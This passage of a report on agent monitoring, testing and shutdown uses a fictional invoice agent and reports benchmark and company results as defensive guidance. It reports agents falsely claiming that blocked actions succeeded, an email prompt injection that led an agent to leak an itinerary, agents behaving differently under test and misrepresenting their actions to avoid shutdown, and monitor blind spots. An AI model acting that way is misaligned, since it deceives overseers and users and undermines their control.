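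### Limits on totals and rates

A monitor can detect some harm only by adding up many actions, as the daily limit per receiving account does for payments. The company could also count changes to suppliers' bank accounts. If there are normally two a month, five in one morning would be a reason to pause further changes.

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) tracks a sensitivity level for each session. The level can rise when the agent reads sensitive data, but it never falls. The system blocks later calls that would break a policy at the current level. For example, an agent that had read personnel records could not email outsiders for the rest of the session, even if it was allowed to at the start.

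Limits on totals and rates need no training data, and a supervisor can easily see why one raised an alarm. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks. But a limit high enough for normal work will miss a single fraud. The trace contains one edit and one payment of $1,850, neither of which would reach a sensible daily limit. These limits are better at capping the loss from repeated fraud or error than at finding the first case.

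### Departure from a behavioural baseline

A monitor can compare each new run with a behavioural baseline, which is a description of normal runs. This method can flag problems that nobody anticipated. Most of the invoice agent's runs consist of the same five calls, so a run that also edits a vendor record would stand out, even if the edit is a legitimate change of address.

*Trajectory Guard* (2026) found that a simple version of this method worked poorly. This version turned each step into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists and looked for unusual results. Its F1 score, which combines the share of problems found with the share of alarms that are correct, stayed below 0.70 out of 1 because averaging hid the odd step among the normal ones. Comparing the run with its task raised the score to about 0.82, but the method still did badly when the format of the records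 changed.

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on sessions labelled as harmless or attacked. The results are in AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked session gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. A detector given only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments scored 0.64. With the text of the arguments and responses, it scored 0.917. XGBoost, a simpler type of model, scored 0.975 and detected 92.7 per cent of attacks, with false alarms on 7.1 per cent of harmless sessions.

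Performance was much worse on a second dataset, which had shorter sessions and subtler attacks. XGBoost detected 64.3 per cent of those attacks and raised false alarms on 27.4 per cent of harmless sessions. Zavrak also shows that using the same tasks in training and testing can exaggerate performance. Doing so raised the score without text from 0.64 to 0.898, because the detector had learned which tools each task used. A company that buys a detector should test it on kinds of work that were not in its training data.

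One of Zavrak's detectors also detected only 36.8 per cent of 57 attacks that altered a tool's input but not its response. Substituting a fraudulent account number is such a change, so the sequence rule's exact comparison is a better way to catch it.

Zavrak's detector classifies a session only after it has ended. *TrajAD* (2026) checks periodically during the run. If it finds an error, it stops the agent before the next step and returns it to the point where the error occurred, so the agent does not have to repeat the whole task.

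### A second model that reads the chain

A second AI model can check whether an agent's actions so far fit its task. It might flag that renewing the document-signing subscription is not part of processing an invoice, even if no rule covers renewals.

Anthropic's checker for Claude Code works in two stages. A fast filter judges each action that could do real damage and is instructed to block it when in doubt. A slower check reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone would block 8.5 per cent of harmless calls and miss 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. Adding the slower check cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real calls, but raised misses to the 17 per cent reported earlier. Anthropic later strengthened the checker after tests by the safety company Apollo Research, and its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

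The checker also reviews work that passes between agents. A sub-agent receives the main agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so a monitor that covered only the sub-agent would treat all of them as authorised. The checker therefore reviews the instructions before the main agent sends them. It reviews the sub-agent's actions again when the results come back, in case something the sub-agent read has manipulated it.

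Other results vary widely. *BraveGuard* (2026) trained guard models on records of agents at work, and the best detected 95.2 per cent of unsafe runs and judged 86.4 per cent of all runs correctly. *ASEval* (2026) tested an off-the-shelf guard model, Qwen3Guard, which detected only 3.3 to 17.8 per cent of harmful runs and raised false alarms on 2.7 to 5.2 per cent of harmless conversations. Qwen3Guard is designed to classify prompts and responses, which may explain why it missed so many harmful actions. Larger general models also make mistakes. *DriftNet* (2026) cites a benchmark in which even leading models had an F1 score of 76.7 per cent when judging whether a run was safe.

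*TRACE* (2026) describes a failure that two trained monitors missed. A user asked an agent to read an email, and text in the email led the agent to forward the user's private itinerary to an outsider. The monitors classified the run as safe because they treated the email's instruction as part of the task. Applying a rule about where private data can be sent would not have required interpreting that instruction.

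Model judges can also trust an agent's description of its own work too much. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to find runs in which an agent wrongly reported success. When each method could flag only 10 per cent of runs, a simple text classifier found 72 per cent of the false reports, while the best model judge found 13 per cent. The judges gave too much weight to confident statements that the task was complete. Half of the classifier's flags were wrong, so the paper recommends it only for choosing which runs people should review.

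OpenAI has used a model to monitor its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends. Over five months, it covered tens of millions of runs and produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own tests. That is less than one alert per 10,000 runs, which is few enough for people to investigate every one, but it does not show how many problems the monitor missed.

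### One harmful run in 40,000

Suppose one of the invoice agent's runs in 40,000 is harmful. At 400 invoices a day, that is one every 100 working days. A monitor detects 90 per cent of harmful runs and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless ones. Over 40,000 runs, it produces:

- 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 correct alarms on average
- 39,999 × 0.01 ≈ 400 false alarms

The chance that any given alarm is real is 0.9 / (0.9 + 400), or 0.22 per cent (about one in 445), even though the monitor correctly classifies 99 per cent of harmless runs.

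Four false alarms a day would take about 20 minutes to check at five minutes each. That is manageable, but the reviewer would find a real case only about once in 111 working days and might stop looking carefully long before then. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) traces this problem to Axelsson's work on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging an alarm without considering how rare the event is. The survey cites one large security centre in which only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

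Raising the detection rate hardly helps, because even a monitor that caught every harmful run would still produce 400 false alarms for each one. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would cut that to 40 per harmful run.

The effect of a false-alarm rate also depends on whether it applies to calls or to whole runs. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of calls could flag up to 4.9 per cent of five-call runs, or about 20 invoices a day. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a monitor with a 5 per cent rate per call would have flagged about 69 per cent of runs if the errors were independent. It actually flagged 59 per cent, because several false alarms often fell in the same run.

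The next table applies published false-alarm rates to the invoice agent's 400 runs and 2,000 calls a day. The detection rates are not directly comparable because the tests used different tasks and attacks.

| Monitor | Harmful cases detected | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | When it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-recipient rule, Kekatos and colleagues | 70.0% | 24.0% of runs | 96 | At the payment |
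| XGBoost on its better dataset, Zavrak | 92.7% | 7.1% of sessions | 28 | After the session |
| Qwen3Guard, *ASEval* | 3.3–17.8% | 2.7–5.2% of conversations | 11–21 | At each turn |
| Two-stage checker, Anthropic | 83% | 0.4% of calls | 8 | Before each risky action |

Test results often hide this problem because a large share of test runs are harmful. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that 97 to 99 per cent of its detector's alarms were correct on a set in which 87 per cent of runs had failed. At realistic failure rates, according to the paper, most alarms would be false, and it recommends setting the alarm threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle.

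Raising a monitor's alarm threshold to reduce false alarms may also remove real ones. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from established monitors and found that 39.4 to 57.9 per cent came from safe runs, depending on the monitor and dataset. True and false alarms had similar scores, so no threshold separated them cleanly. Yan and colleagues trained a program to group likely false alarms in a queue for review, and every alarm stayed in force until a person checked it.

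### Which alarms should block an action

If every alarm shut down the invoice agent, the monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would shut it down by mistake about four times a day. If each alarm held only the payment that triggered it, about four suppliers a day might wait a few hours for their money. The automatic response should therefore be narrow and easy to undo.

The sequence rule can hold payments automatically because its false alarms do little harm. It stops the first payment to an honest supplier's new account only if nobody has confirmed the account, and the company wants that confirmation anyway. A departure from the baseline is weaker evidence, so it could move an invoice to the top of the list the supervisor reviews before the evening payment run.

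Blocking an action does not have to end the task. Anthropic's checker, like Cursor's, lets the agent look for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one extra attempt rather than a failed task. After three refusals in a row or 20 in one session, Anthropic's checker stops the agent and escalates to a person.

### Combining signals

A company can reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only when two signals flag the same run. The table assumes that each signal alone detects 90 per cent of harmful runs and flags 1 per cent of harmless ones.

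| When the company raises an alarm | Harmful runs detected | False alarms in 40,000 runs | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 90% | 400 | 0.22% |
| Either of two independent signals | 99% | 796 | 0.12% |
| Both of two independent signals | 81% | 4 | 17% |
| Both signals, which share a tenth of their false alarms | 81% | 40 | 2% |

Requiring both signals misses about twice as many harmful runs, but makes each alarm much more likely to be correct. The last row is more realistic than the third because one harmless event often triggers several signals. A new supplier, for example, may have an unfamiliar email address, a new bank account and an unusual amount. Two models that read the same text are also likely to make the same mistakes, while a signal from the bank-account log and one from the email system should overlap less.

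Risk-based alerting combines weak signals into one score instead of requiring all of them to be present. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested it on eight sets of general security alerts. They scored each alert by its severity, its rarity, the number and variety of other alerts at about the same time, and whether it departed from a regular schedule. The combined score had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the best single signal and 0.72 for severity alone. Reviewers can start with the highest score and work down until time runs out.

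None of those datasets came from AI agents, but the method should still carry over fairly easily because it needs no training data and staff can see how each signal contributed to the score. The invoice company could give points for a new account, a new sender and an unusual amount, then review the ten highest-scoring invoices each day. The sequence rule should still hold payments whatever their score.

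### Log volume and privacy

The eight fields for 2,000 calls a day take up little space. The text the model reads can take up far more, because the harness sends the earlier text again on every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 words, a 50-turn run contains 100,000 words, but a log that saved the full text at every turn would hold 2.55 million. The company can avoid this by storing each document or message once and referring to it by number. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry's designers dropped separate events for each message because they flooded the records of long conversations.

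The text may also include salaries, bank details or private messages, so a log that copied all of it would become another sensitive database. OpenAI advises keeping references and details of decisions while limiting the content itself. In Zavrak's results, however, detection was poor without the text of the calls. Sequence rules need much less information. The bank-account rule can work with a vendor number, a change number and a confirmation, so the company can run it on every payment and reserve access to the full text for investigators with an open case.

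### Tools outside the monitored boundary

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools may act outside the boundary a monitoring system covers. If the invoice agent still used the shared automation server, the gateway would record that the agent had started a job, but not that the job had read the HR database, because the server would make that connection itself. The company would need records from both the server and the database, with the same trace ID in each.

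For systems that cannot store a trace ID, the company can compare records instead. Every payment on the bank statement should match a payment in the gateway's log, and every change in the vendor database should match an edit by the agent or a member of staff. A payment without a match reached the bank by a route that the company is not monitoring. This comparison takes a day or more, so it can find gaps in the records but will seldom stop a payment.

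### Harm completed before an alert

*ASEval* notes that a monitor may flag a dangerous run too late to prevent the harm. A monitor that reviews runs within 30 minutes would find the payment in the sample trace long after the agent had submitted it. If the company holds payments until the evening, the supervisor can still cancel it, but an email containing personnel records would already have gone out.

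The company should match each monitor to the time available for review. Slow reviews by a model are useful for drafts, held payments and edits that staff can reverse. Outgoing messages and immediate payments need a check before the call takes effect, even if that means using a simpler check.

### Chains spread over several tasks or agents

The edit and the payment in the sample trace are easy to connect because they belong to the same task. But the agent could also edit the vendor record and pay the supplier's next invoice three weeks later, under another trace ID. Or, if the company has divided the work, one agent could make the edit and another the payment. A monitor that examined one trace at a time would find nothing wrong with the edit or the payment.

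The sequence rule covers these cases because it starts from the vendor and looks up the latest change of bank account, whichever task or agent made it. The vendor record should keep its warning until someone confirms the account, however long that takes, because an unconfirmed account does not become safer with age. Time limits suit permissions that should expire. For example, Kekatos and colleagues tested timed rules on logs they had written themselves, including one that allowed a data export only within 24 hours of the user's consent.

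The agencies describe a harder case, in which several agents together approve payments or update records incorrectly. Each agent makes only part of the decision, and their logs are separate, so investigators struggle to find the cause. The agencies recommend one audit log for all exchanges between agents. At the fictional company, that log should allow searches by vendor, bank account and invoice as well as by trace ID, because the person investigating a missing payment will usually start with the vendor's name.

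## Testing the limits and stopping an agent

Testing before launch can reveal that a limit on an agent doesn't work, which the company might otherwise discover while investigating a missing payment. Testing cannot rule out every failure, so the company also needs a practised way to stop the agent and undo what it has done.

### A test plan for the invoice agent

If a tester asks the invoice agent to pay twice the amount on a purchase order and the agent declines, the tester has tested only the model, because no oversized payment reached the payment limit. To test the limit, the tester should send the same payment directly to a test copy of the payment service, using the agent's test credentials but not the model. The limit passes only if the service's own records show that it refused the payment. OpenAI similarly advises testers to follow harmful content to the affected system and confirm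 there that the limit held.

| Test | Example | What the affected systems must show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | An invoice matches its purchase order | One payment, for the right amount, to the account on file |
| Ambiguous task | Two open purchase orders fit one invoice | No payment, and the invoice in the clerk's queue |
| Impossible task | The clerk asks the agent to pay a supplier and confirm by email, but the payment service is refusing all payments | No payment, and no email that reports one |
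| Misleading content | A supplier's message wrongly says that finance has approved a higher price | No payment above the purchase order |
| Two tools that are safe alone | The agent edits a supplier's bank account and then pays the supplier | The new account still pending, and the payment sent to the old one |
| Failed control | The gateway cannot load its rules | Every tool call refused, and an alert to the gateway's owner |

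An agent that refused everything would pass most of these tests, so each test that should end in a refusal needs a counterpart that looks the same but should succeed. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) calls this counterpart a safe twin. In the twin of the misleading message, finance really has approved the higher price and the purchase order shows it, so the agent should pay. Testers also need to check records that the agent should have left alone. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of 555 business tasks, checks for changes to protected data as well as the final result.

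Eight tools make 28 pairs, which a tester could cover in under five hours at ten minutes per pair. The order of the calls matters because editing an account before a payment is more dangerous than editing it afterwards. Testing pairs will not reveal every harmful chain, but it will cover the two-call fraud and data leak already marked on the company's map.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend chaos testing for failed controls. Testers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest behaves. They could cut the gateway's connection to the authorization server, fill the disk that holds the logs, or switch off the hold on new bank accounts. If a payment to an unconfirmed account goes through with the hold off, the company has learned that no other control would stop it.

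*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an emulated environment cannot reproduce every external side effect. The company should therefore run a few checks in production, limited to those it can make harmless. For example, it could try to pay one cent to an unconfirmed account that it owns. The hold should stop the payment, but if it doesn't, the company loses nothing.

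The Australian Signals Directorate says agents may also behave differently when they are being tested. Test invoices should therefore look like real ones and arrive among the day's ordinary work, with their payments blocked at a later step.

### Testing again after a change

A test result applies to one combination of model, harness, instructions, tools and permissions, so the company should record all of them with the result. Direct checks on the limits need no model and take little time, so the company can run them after every change. Tests of the agent's behaviour need many repetitions. The company should rerun them when the model, instructions or tools change, including when a provider replaces a model without changing its name.

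Switching to a more capable model can make an agent less safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes "security by incompetence", in which an agent starts to follow an attacker's instructions but cannot finish the task. A more capable model might finish it. Testers should record whether each attack failed because the agent ignored it, a control blocked it, or the agent tried to carry it out and could not. They should count the last case as a failed test.

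### Benchmarks in business-like settings

The benchmark by Sadon and colleagues is the closest to the invoice agent's work. In October 2026 they ran 19 current models three times on each of 41 tasks in simulated companies. The agents could call every operation of ten business products, including the customer database Salesforce, the support system Zendesk and the chat service Slack. A gateway let the agents read data but blocked and recorded every change they attempted. Software flagged suspicious runs, and a person judged each one. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40 per cent) contained a violation.

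False claims about actions or records were the most common violation, occurring in 290 runs. In one task, the user asked the agent to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic. The gateway blocked the correction, but in 10 of 57 runs the agent told the clinic that it had updated the record. The invoice agent could make the same mistake by telling a supplier that a blocked payment had gone out. False text in the records misled the agents in another 266 runs. When messages in two Slack channels wrongly said that a solved support ticket had been reopened, agents reported the ticket as open in 47 of 57 runs, although Zendesk still showed it as solved.

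The overall scores are a poor guide to choosing a model for a particular job. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lowest overall violation rate, at 22 per cent, but on refunds and order support Opus 5.5 committed violations in 12 of 18 runs and Astra in none. On confidential fields and planted documents, Opus 5.5 committed them in 3 of 36 runs and Astra in 12. Amazon's Nova Pro had an overall rate of 23 per cent but did the task correctly in only 30 of its 122 answered runs.

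None of these rates predicts how often the invoice agent would cause harm. The gateway blocked every change, so the models had unusually many chances to misreport a refusal. Most tasks used a general data analyst prompt that did not mention safety, and no person approved the agents' actions. Scoring also affected the rates, and a ruling the researchers added after their first results raised the rate for Opus 5.5 from 17 to 22 per cent. The kinds of failure are more likely than the percentages to carry over to other deployments, so a company can reuse the test design and write its own tasks.

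*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether checkers could recognise actions whose safety depends on earlier steps. It paired 100 risky runs with harmless ones that ended in the same action. A checker given only the final action detected 9 per cent of the violations, while one that reconstructed the state of the work, including approvals and data sensitivity, detected 96 per cent. The invoice company could build similar pairs in which the final payment is identical but only one of the two bank accounts has been confirmed.

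The researchers also audited a marketing agent at an e-commerce company for four weeks. It completed 92 per cent of its tasks, and only 8 per cent of outcomes broke a rule. But in 61 per cent of risky runs, no control had removed the violation, which was the researchers' measure of remaining risk. In one case, the agent was about to send a campaign draft containing internal prices to an outside marketing platform. Counting only completed harm would have missed such cases. The audit covered one anonymous company, so the 61 per cent figure may not be typical.

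Other benchmarks are further from office work. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work through a command line, using 40 tasks and 56 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 19.6 per cent of runs on average, ranging from 3.2 to 41.9 per cent across the 19 models, many of which were old or small. *INFUSE* limits these rates to the one harness it used, so a company running the same model in a different harness should expect a different figure.

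### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the company runs 300 test invoices and finds no failures. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for checked payments, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent, or an average of about four failures a day at 400 invoices a day. The rule comes from the chance of seeing no failures, which is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ if the agent fails on each invoice independently with probability *p*. When *p* is 1 per cent, that chance is about 4.9 per cent, so any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95 per cent of such tests.

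The true failure rate could be much lower, but this test would not show it. An agent that failed on one invoice in 1,000 would pass all 300 trials about 74 per cent of the time.

| Independent trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at 400 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Up to 38 |
| 129 | 2.3% | Up to 9 |
| 300 | 1.0% | Up to 4 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 0.4, or two in a five-day week |

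Running the same 30 invoices ten times each does not amount to 300 independent trials. If the agent always treats a given invoice the same way, the bound stays at 9.5 per cent. The test invoices also have to resemble the real ones, because a sample without any foreign suppliers provides no bound for invoices from them.

This calculation applies to the model, whose behaviour varies from run to run. A fixed rule in the payment service should give the same answer to the same request every time, so the company can learn more about the limit by testing three payments, one just below it, one exactly at it and one just above, than by testing 300 ordinary invoices.

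### Why attackers and new models weaken the result

The second figure in the table matches a published result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The 2.3 per cent bound applies only to attacks like those tested, and attackers have good reason to try other kinds.

A public competition shows how much persistence helps attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so attackers kept finding attacks that worked. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 22 per cent of the time, but 3,000 would produce 15 successes on average.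 Participants could see more of the agent's conversation than most real attackers could, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as a real-world frequency.

A clean result also depends on the skill of whoever ran the test. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 100 synthetic scenarios, with defences outside the model switched off. Against three weaker automated attackers, the model held out for 150 tries in every scenario. Against a stronger one, it held out for 150 tries in 87 scenarios, and for the full budget of up to 320 tries in only 66.

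Moving a model to a different setting can have a similar effect. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which reports the attacks on the 12 published defences described earlier, concludes that testing can show that a defence is broken but cannot prove that it is robust.

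### Stopping the run and revoking its authority

Suppose an administrator mistakenly switches off the hold on new bank accounts at 09:00. At 14:00, the finance supervisor notices a pending $1,850 payment to an account nobody has confirmed. The evening payment run has not started, so the money is still in the company's account. This is already an incident under OpenAI's definition, which includes failures that could plausibly lead to an unauthorised effect.

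The supervisor first stops the run with a control that ends the agent's process and prevents the harness from starting another. The control has to work outside the model because a message telling the agent to stop is only more text for the model to interpret, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown. Staff should copy the logs and the agent's context before they delete the environment it ran in.

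The next step is to revoke the agent's authority, because stopping the process does not cancel tokens that other programs already hold. Suppose a less careful company gave its agent a broad token valid for 15 minutes, and an intruder copied it just before the stop. At one action every two seconds, the intruder could take 15 × 60 / 2 = 450 actions after the agent stopped. Revoking the token without stopping the agent is also not enough, because a job that has already started can continue and the agent still has any data it has read.

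The invoice agent's short-lived tokens leave less to clean up when the agent is stopped. The authorization server can reject the task token immediately because no other service accepts it. Other services may check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires unless the authorization server notifies them or they check with it before each consequential action.

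At 14:00, the supervisor does not know whether the problem involves one supplier or fifty, so it is safer to suspend all payments, outgoing emails and record changes, then restore them one at a time as the cause becomes clear. This is a broader suspension than OpenAI recommends. Its advice is to revoke the narrowest affected authority so that useful work can continue.

### Sub-agents, queued work and repairs

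Work that the agent has started or scheduled may continue without it.

| Where work may remain | What staff should do |
|---|---|
| A sub-agent looking for a delivery note | End its process and revoke its separate token |
| Payments waiting for the evening run | Hold every payment the agent has submitted since 09:00 |
| Draft emails and pending vendor changes | Freeze them until someone has checked them |
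| Overnight runs and automatic retries | Disable the schedule and clear the retries |
| Notes in the agent's memory | Set them aside, because a false note could mislead the next run |

The delegation chain lists the sub-agents, provided the company has recorded it. The overnight runs need a separate check because they use a different identity, so revoking the daytime agent's credentials would not affect them.

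Staff then establish what changed. They should start from 09:00, when the hold was switched off, because earlier payments may also have gone to false accounts. If the agent handles its 400 invoices evenly over eight hours, it could have made 250 payments by 14:00. A program can compare each receiving account with the vendor's last confirmed account, so that staff review only the mismatches. It should use records from the payment service and vendor database, not the agent's own report. Staff should also check whether data left the company and whether other agents used the altered vendor record.

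Staff have to make the repairs in the right order. They switch the hold back on, restore the supplier's old account number and cancel the $1,850 payment before releasing the legitimate payments, because releasing the queue first could send more money to the false account.

OpenAI advises companies to write down the conditions for restarting an agent in advance. Here, a test should show that the hold works, the vendor records should match the confirmed accounts, and someone should have checked all the queued work. The company should also know why one administrator could switch off the hold without triggering an alert, because giving the agent a stricter instruction would not fix that weakness. It should also add the incident to its permanent tests.

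### Who may halt the agent

Any clerk who works with the invoice agent should be able to pause it without asking permission. A mistaken pause does little harm because payments wait until evening anyway, but the agent may keep running for an hour if a clerk has to find a manager first. Only a named person with more authority should be able to restart the agent, and that person should not be the one whose mistake caused the incident. The pause control needs its own login so that it still works if the company's single sign-on fails, and the agent must have no access to the control.

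Software can also halt an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. OpenAI recommends limiting automated responses to tightly bounded containment actions that the deploying company has approved in advance, and leaving material or ambiguous cases to people. A company can follow both recommendations. For example, the gateway could suspend payments to one supplier after several refused requests, but leave the decision to stop the whole agent to the supervisor. If a broad halt were automatic, an attacker could easily disrupt the business by triggering it repeatedly.

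### Stopping an agent that a business process depends on

Staff will hesitate to stop an agent if suppliers then go unpaid. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends graceful degradation, which means keeping part of a system working when another part fails. The invoice company could prepare three fallback levels:

1. The agent continues to match invoices with read-only tools but cannot pay, email or edit anything.
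2. The agent stops completely. A conventional program pays invoices that match exactly, and clerks handle the rest.
3. The program stops too, and clerks pay only urgent invoices by hand.

If 20 per cent of the 400 invoices need a person at the second level, checking them is nearly a full-time job. Checking all of them would take more than four people, so at the third level clerks have to sort invoices by due date and leave those that can wait. The conventional program must have its own credentials, because revoking a login it shares with the agent would stop both.

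The company can also return to an earlier version of the model or harness that it knows works. This helps when an update caused the problem, but it would not have restored the hold on new accounts.

A three-day stop at the third level could leave almost 1,200 invoices waiting. If the agent cleared them all on its first morning back, a remaining fault would affect three days' work at once. If it instead processed 100 old invoices a day on top of the usual 400, it would clear the backlog in 12 days and staff would have time to notice a problem. The agent can process urgent invoices first.

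### What a drill should measure

OpenAI recommends running drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, including scenarios such as a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The person running the drill could make ten false changes in a test copy of the company's systems, start a sub-agent, leave a payment in the queue and then raise the alarm.

| Measure | How to record it |
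|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the first harmful action to the first response by a person |
| Time to halt | From the order to stop until the last action that any system accepts |
| Actions after the order | Count them in the receiving systems' logs |
| Changes found | Compare the responders' list with the ten false changes |
| Time to recover | Until the records are correct and the fallback is handling invoices |

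The time to halt should run until the connected systems stop accepting the agent's tokens, even if its process ends sooner. If the process ends after one minute but the email system accepts its token for another nine, the halt took ten minutes.

OpenAI does not set target times for stopping an agent, so the company must base them on the loss it could accept. At 400 invoices over eight hours, the agent makes a payment about every 72 seconds. If stopping it takes ten minutes, it can make about eight more payments, or up to $16,000 with the illustrative limit of $2,000 each. Staff can prevent that loss if they cancel the payments before the evening run. Emails leave immediately, so their target has to be much shorter.

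At least one drill should take place at night, when the agent runs with nobody signed in. The supervisor may be asleep, and the person on call may never have used the pause control.

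## How organisations have applied these principles

The invoice agent is fictional and its limits are untested in practice, but five technology companies have described agents that they run or sell. Stripe, a payments company, uses agents to write code. Uber and the delivery company DoorDash have built gateways through which their internal agents reach tools. Salesforce sells agents to other businesses, and OpenAI has described how it contains its own models during training and when staff use them.

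None of the five organisations is a bank, an insurer or a public body, although Stripe's code handles payments. Companies with poor controls also have little reason to write about them, so these accounts are more useful as a source of designs than as evidence of common practice. Salesforce and OpenAI have a reason to make their work look good because they sell agents. The other three do not sell the systems they describe, but Stripe and DoorDash have a similar reason because they advertise engineering jobs beside their accounts.

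### Curated actions at Salesforce

In *Re-Architecting Enterprise Applications for an Agentic System of Action*, Pack argues that most business software leaves part of each process to the user's judgment. A clerk can see that an order is an exception, but an agent needs explicit conditions to recognise one. Salesforce therefore packages operations as actions, each with a stated purpose, constraints and a known outcome. Its applications include more than 15 specialised agents and about 450 of these actions.

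An action can be much narrower than the operation it uses. A raw database call might change any field in a vendor record, while an action for updating a postal address would change only the address. But agents can still combine curated actions in many ways. If 450 actions were divided evenly among 15 agents, each would have 30, enough for 24.3 million different sequences of five calls, compared with 32,768 for the invoice agent's eight tools.

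The 450 actions are only those Salesforce supplies. Customers can add more from thousands of APIs, so what an agent can reach depends on what its owner has connected.

Salesforce combines agents with conventional workflows. The agent chooses an action, which then runs through a fixed process that developers have already validated. Pack says that some tasks require human approval but does not specify which.

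Salesforce wants customers to be able to reply to shipping notices, which used to be one-way messages. This gives agents more untrusted content to read, since fraudsters can reply too, and a reply can trigger further actions, by default without a person's involvement. Pack does not discuss prompt injection, whose credentials the agents use or how Salesforce monitors action chains. The article also has no measured results, so its claim that the design keeps agents predictable is untested.

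### Stripe's coding agents and their disposable machines

Stripe calls its coding agents minions. According to Stripe's *Minions*, an engineer usually starts one by tagging it in a Slack discussion. The minion reads the discussion and any linked pages, writes and tests the code, and prepares a pull request without further help. Stripe now merges more than 1,300 pull requests a week that contain no human-written code. The code the minions change is part of a system that handles well over $1 trillion in payments a year.

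Each minion works on a devbox, the same type of cloud machine that Stripe's engineers use. The devbox holds the source code but cannot reach real user data, production services or arbitrary internet addresses. Stripe keeps a pool of devboxes running so that a new one is ready within ten seconds, which makes it practical to use a clean machine for each task.

Because most mistakes should stay on one devbox, Stripe lets minions run commands without asking permission. Instead, the engineer who started the run checks the finished code, then asks a colleague to review it. This avoids many small approval requests, but people must still review 1,300 pull requests a week, or 260 each working day. If each review took 15 minutes, they would take 65 hours a day, which is full-time work for about eight people. Stripe does not report how long its reviewers take or how many faults they find.

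A devbox cannot contain everything a minion does, because minions also call tools that act on other systems. Stripe's shared MCP server, Toolshed, offers nearly 500 tools for internal systems and outside services. Minions receive a small set by default, and engineers can add groups of tools to their own minions. A separate security framework blocks destructive actions, though Stripe does not explain how the framework recognises them. A company that copies this design should also check for disclosure, because a block on destructive actions may not stop an agent from posting confidential text to an outside service.

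Stripe takes some choices away from the model. Its coding agents, called minions, follow blueprints, which are programs that alternate between steps where the agent decides and steps that run ordinary code. For example, the agent decides how to implement a change, but ordinary code runs the style checks and submits the result for testing. After two rounds of the full automated tests, the work goes back to the engineer even if some tests still fail. Stripe chose this limit to save time and computing costs, but it also gives a persistent agent fewer chances to find a way around an obstacle.

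Engineers can see a minion's decisions and actions on a web page during the run or afterwards. Stripe does not mention automatic monitoring of action chains or say whose credentials minions use. The number of merged pull requests shows that reviewers accept a lot of the work. Readers would also need figures for faults and security incidents to judge whether the work is safe, and Stripe does not give them.

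### Tracing a request through several agents at Uber

An engineer at Uber might ask an agent to deal with a system alert. A second agent finds that the system is fine but the alert is misconfigured, and a third opens a pull request to change the alert's threshold. As Mathew, Borole and Huang explain in *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (2026), the pull request would name the third agent but contain no record of the engineer. Uber saw the same pattern in many kinds of work.

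Uber now gives every agent its own identity, built on SPIFFE. Several steps lead to a token:

1. The workload that hosts the agent obtains a credential that proves which workload it is.
2. The agent's software sends this credential to a central token service and names the agent or system it wants to call.
3. The token service checks a registry to confirm that this agent may run in that workload.
4. It issues a token that works for one recipient and lasts a few minutes.

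The token lists each participant so far, such as the engineer, the first agent and the second. Uber adapted the token exchange standard so that its gateway can check this whole chain, not just the current actor, when deciding whether to allow a call. For example, it could refuse a request that had passed through an agent with no legitimate reason to access the system being called.

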